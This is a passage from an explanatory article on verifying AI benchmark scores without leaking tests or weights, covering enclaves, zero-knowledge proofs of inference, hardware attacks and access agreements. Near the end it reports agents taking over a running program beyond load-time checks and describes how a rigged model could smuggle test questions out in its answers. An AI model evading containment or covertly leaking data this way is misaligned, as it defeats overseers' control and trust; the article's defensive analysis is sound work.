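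According to *Double Blind Evals*, the slowest parts of the process are now the legal agreements and code review, not the computing. This trial used a single graphics chip, but the largest models need many, so the next step is to link enclaves on several machines.

### Encrypted models at MedPerf

Medical benchmarks have the same conflict, but with patient records instead of test questions. MedPerf, the federated platform, normally sends the model to the hospital, where somebody could copy it. In 2026 it also ran encrypted medical imaging models in Confidential Space, Google's enclave service, which is meant to prevent such copying. But unless a hospital has suitable hardware of its own, it may have to let its scans leave the building in encrypted form. Some hospitals' rules may make that harder to arrange than a contract that forbids copying the model.

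### What it costs without a graphics chip

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of using an enclave. They ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in an Amazon enclave without access to a graphics chip (GPU) and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The table compares the enclave with the same number of processor cores outside an enclave and with an ordinary GPU.

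| | Enclave, four cores | No enclave, four cores | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

By Schnabl and colleagues' own prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The overhead they report, 21.7 times, is the ratio for the ordinary processor. A test that takes a million tokens would cost $58 and run for more than six days in the enclave, compared with $1.20 and less than an hour and a half on the GPU.

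The enclave causes little of the delay. It slowed the processor by about a tenth, and it roughly doubled the price because part of the rented machine has to stay outside the enclave. The rest of the delay comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected that enclaves with GPUs could bring the overhead down to about five times, still far above NVIDIA's 5%.

Fitting the model into the enclave's memory required quantising it, which probably explains part of the lower accuracy. The enclave can certify that the quantised model came from the original, but the quantised model's score is only an estimate of how the model that customers use would score.

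*Attestable Audits* goes further than the Google trial by having the enclave publish the result in a public log, together with the hashes of the model, the test and the scoring code. The developer can later serve customers from an enclave too, which will not start if the model's hash differs from the one in the log. Customers then get a signed record that the model answering them is the one that was tested. Statistical tests can show only with some probability whether a model has been substituted. This record would settle the question, provided the developer is willing to run its service this way.

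Some developers are exploring enclaves for other reasons. Anthropic has studied using them to keep customers' data private and to protect its weights from theft, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, according to Miller. If enclaves become normal for paying customers, a host could get similar protection without organising a special trial. The host would still need the code to be public, because otherwise the developer could attest to a program that saves the questions.

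### Proving a score with mathematics

An enclave's guarantee no longer holds if someone compromises its chip. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that relies on cryptography alone. The developer first publishes a hash of its weights, which commits it to one model. It then runs the test and publishes the results with a zero-knowledge proof, a file that lets anyone check, without learning the weights, that the committed model produced those results.

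A simpler check gives an idea of how verification can take less work than the computation. Language models spend most of their time multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose the developer claims that

(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50)

where a semicolon starts a new row. The host picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3. It multiplies the second table by them, which gives 28 and 38, and then the first table by those results, which gives 104 and 236. If the claim is true, multiplying the developer's answer by 2 and 3 must also give 104 and 236, and it does. With 51 in place of 50, the last number would have been 239.

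For tables with 5,000 rows and columns, redoing the multiplication by the ordinary method takes 125 billion individual multiplications, while the check takes 75 million. The developer must commit to its answer before it learns the random numbers, or it could choose errors that cancel out. Zero-knowledge systems perform related checks on numbers that the developer has committed to but keeps hidden.

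Producing such a proof is the most demanding part. The proof system requires exact whole numbers, whereas models normally run on rounded decimals whose last digits can vary with the hardware. The developer also has to commit to the intermediate results of the calculation. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), that is about 600 billion numbers for 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters.

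This long limited the method to small models. One earlier system could prove GPT-2's calculations in about 22 seconds, and another took under 15 minutes per answer for models of up to 13 billion parameters. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model. In October, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proved an evaluation result directly in 16 to 131 seconds, for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters.

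In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which overcame the earlier limit on model size. It works on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Solberg's system, Sable, appeared the same month. The figures for FlashProve come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and Solberg's comparison of the two systems.

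| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one graphics chip | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply |
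| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overheads are not directly comparable because the two teams used different chips and baselines. Sable is unsuitable for closed models because about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights.

This is already practical for some benchmarks. If a test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions of up to 1,024 tokens each, and each answer is a single letter, a proof of one token per question is enough. FlashProve would need about 2.6 hours on one H100 for such a test, after 39 minutes of preparing the model. The host would receive about 19 gigabytes of proofs and could check them in about six hours on a single processor thread. Longer answers need an optional check of every token, which is less strict about whether the model would have chosen each one. Neither system is close to handling an AI agent that works through millions of tokens.

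The proven score also belongs to a slightly different model. After FlashProve converts Maverick to whole numbers, the model's top-ranked next token differs from the original's at 7% to 9% of positions. For two of Sable's three models, scores fell by at most 1.7 percentage points on two common benchmarks. If a developer sells the original model but proves a score for the converted one, the proof does not cover the small gap between them.

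The bigger drawback for a host with a hidden test is that the developer has to see the questions, because it produces the proof by running the model. In *zkLLMPoT*, the test is public from the start. Proofs of this kind protect the model and reveal whether the model at the endpoint has been swapped, but the host still needs fresh questions for every round. They would suit the interface version of the ITU platform, where the host has to replace its cases anyway. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting held by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports particular interest in proving that a running model is the version that outsiders evaluated.

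### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on enclaves in recent servers. They placed a device built from parts costing less than $1,000 between the processor and the memory, and recovered keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can forge an attestation for an unprotected machine, and the host would then send its test there. The trial with Gemini relied on TDX, the Intel technology that TEE.fail attacked.

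Schnabl and colleagues cite two earlier attacks: BadRAM, which makes two memory addresses lead to the same place, and Heckler, in which the cloud company's software sends an enclave false interrupts (signals that tell a processor to stop and deal with something else). Chip makers can fix some of these flaws with new firmware. The attestation includes the firmware version, so a host can refuse machines that have not installed the fix.

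Updates help less against someone with tools and physical access to the server. Chip makers mostly don't promise protection against such attacks. NVIDIA's stated protection for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The host's best defence is to keep the server in a building that the developer does not control. An attacker would then have to get into a guarded data centre, find the right machine and open it unnoticed. That is a lot of trouble for a benchmark score, but perhaps not for a leading model's weights.

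The parties also have to trust the chip maker, whose lowest-level software is closed-source. A dishonest or careless maker could leak its keys. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same evaluation on chips from several makers, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This makes it harder to pass off a false score, but it also makes secrets easier to steal, because the test and the model are then in several enclaves and an attacker has to break only one. A host that mainly wants to keep its questions secret is better off with a single well-guarded machine.

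### Leaks and errors that the hardware does not stop

Even a perfect enclave has to release some output, and a dishonest developer could use it to leak the test. A score in whole percentage points could hide very little of the test, since it carries less than seven bits of information, about as much as one letter. But if the developer received 1,000 of the model's written answers to look for errors, a rigged model could have copied the questions into them in disguised form. In the Gemini trial the answers went to AVERI, which avoids this problem but gives the evaluator material for imitating the model. The safest arrangement is to release one rounded score in a format fixed in advance and to limit the number of runs, since a developer could still probe for answers by comparing repeated scores.

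Mistakes in the approved code can expose the secrets an enclave is meant to protect. Miller reports that OpenRouter disconnected three companies after HD Moore's campaign. One was apparently a provider that runs all its models in enclaves, although such providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. This is a reason to test an enclave service with fake secrets before trusting it with a real benchmark, though a single case does not show what went wrong.

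Proof systems can have bugs too. FlashProve uses Lean to prove that its protocol is sound, and one of its two verifiers is written in Lean. It does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the faster program people will normally use match exactly, so a person still has to compare them.

*Double Blind Evals* suggests that enclaves might one day also help contain dangerous models, since if a model changed its harness or sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. This seems too optimistic, because the enclave hashes the software only as it loads. An agent that took over a running program, as OpenAI's agents did in July, would not change those hashes. To detect this, the system would have to measure the program again during the run, in a way the agent could not interfere with.

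Attestation also cannot show that a test is good. If Epoch had run the first version of FrontierMath in an enclave, the hardware would have signed scores based on a faulty answer key. It would also have signed OpenAI's score without showing that OpenAI already had most of the problems. A host could let an independent expert review the test under a non-disclosure agreement, then publish the hash of the approved version. The attestation would then link the score to the test the expert reviewed.

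### Agreeing on access

The legal work that slowed the Gemini trial would be easier if developers and evaluators did not have to negotiate each arrangement from scratch. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, proposes common terms. It draws on three workshops and discussions with a total of 39 experts.

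It distinguishes six types of access, ranging from sending questions to a model to working with its internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. For each type, it rates seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

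An evaluator who can only send questions can do less damage than one who can read the weights, so the developer can match the precautions to the level of access. Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual precautions and assign each one to the developer, the evaluator or both. For example, the developer should grant only the access a test needs, and only for a limited time. They also want evaluators and developers to use the same names for levels of access, adopt shared security standards and revise those standards as new threats appear.

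Most of the seven risks involve a developer losing control of its model. A benchmark host would have to add the risk of its own questions leaking, and the contract should cover both. It could state who may see the prompts and answers, who controls the building, which attestation each side accepts, and what happens if somebody defeats the hardware's security a year later. A thief may have kept encrypted copies of the traffic that the new attack makes readable, so the host needs to know which questions to retire.

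The severity ratings are the experts' judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project, and people from leading AI companies took part in the workshops. The report covers only closed models and private evaluators, not government regulators, who may be able to demand access that a benchmark host has to negotiate.
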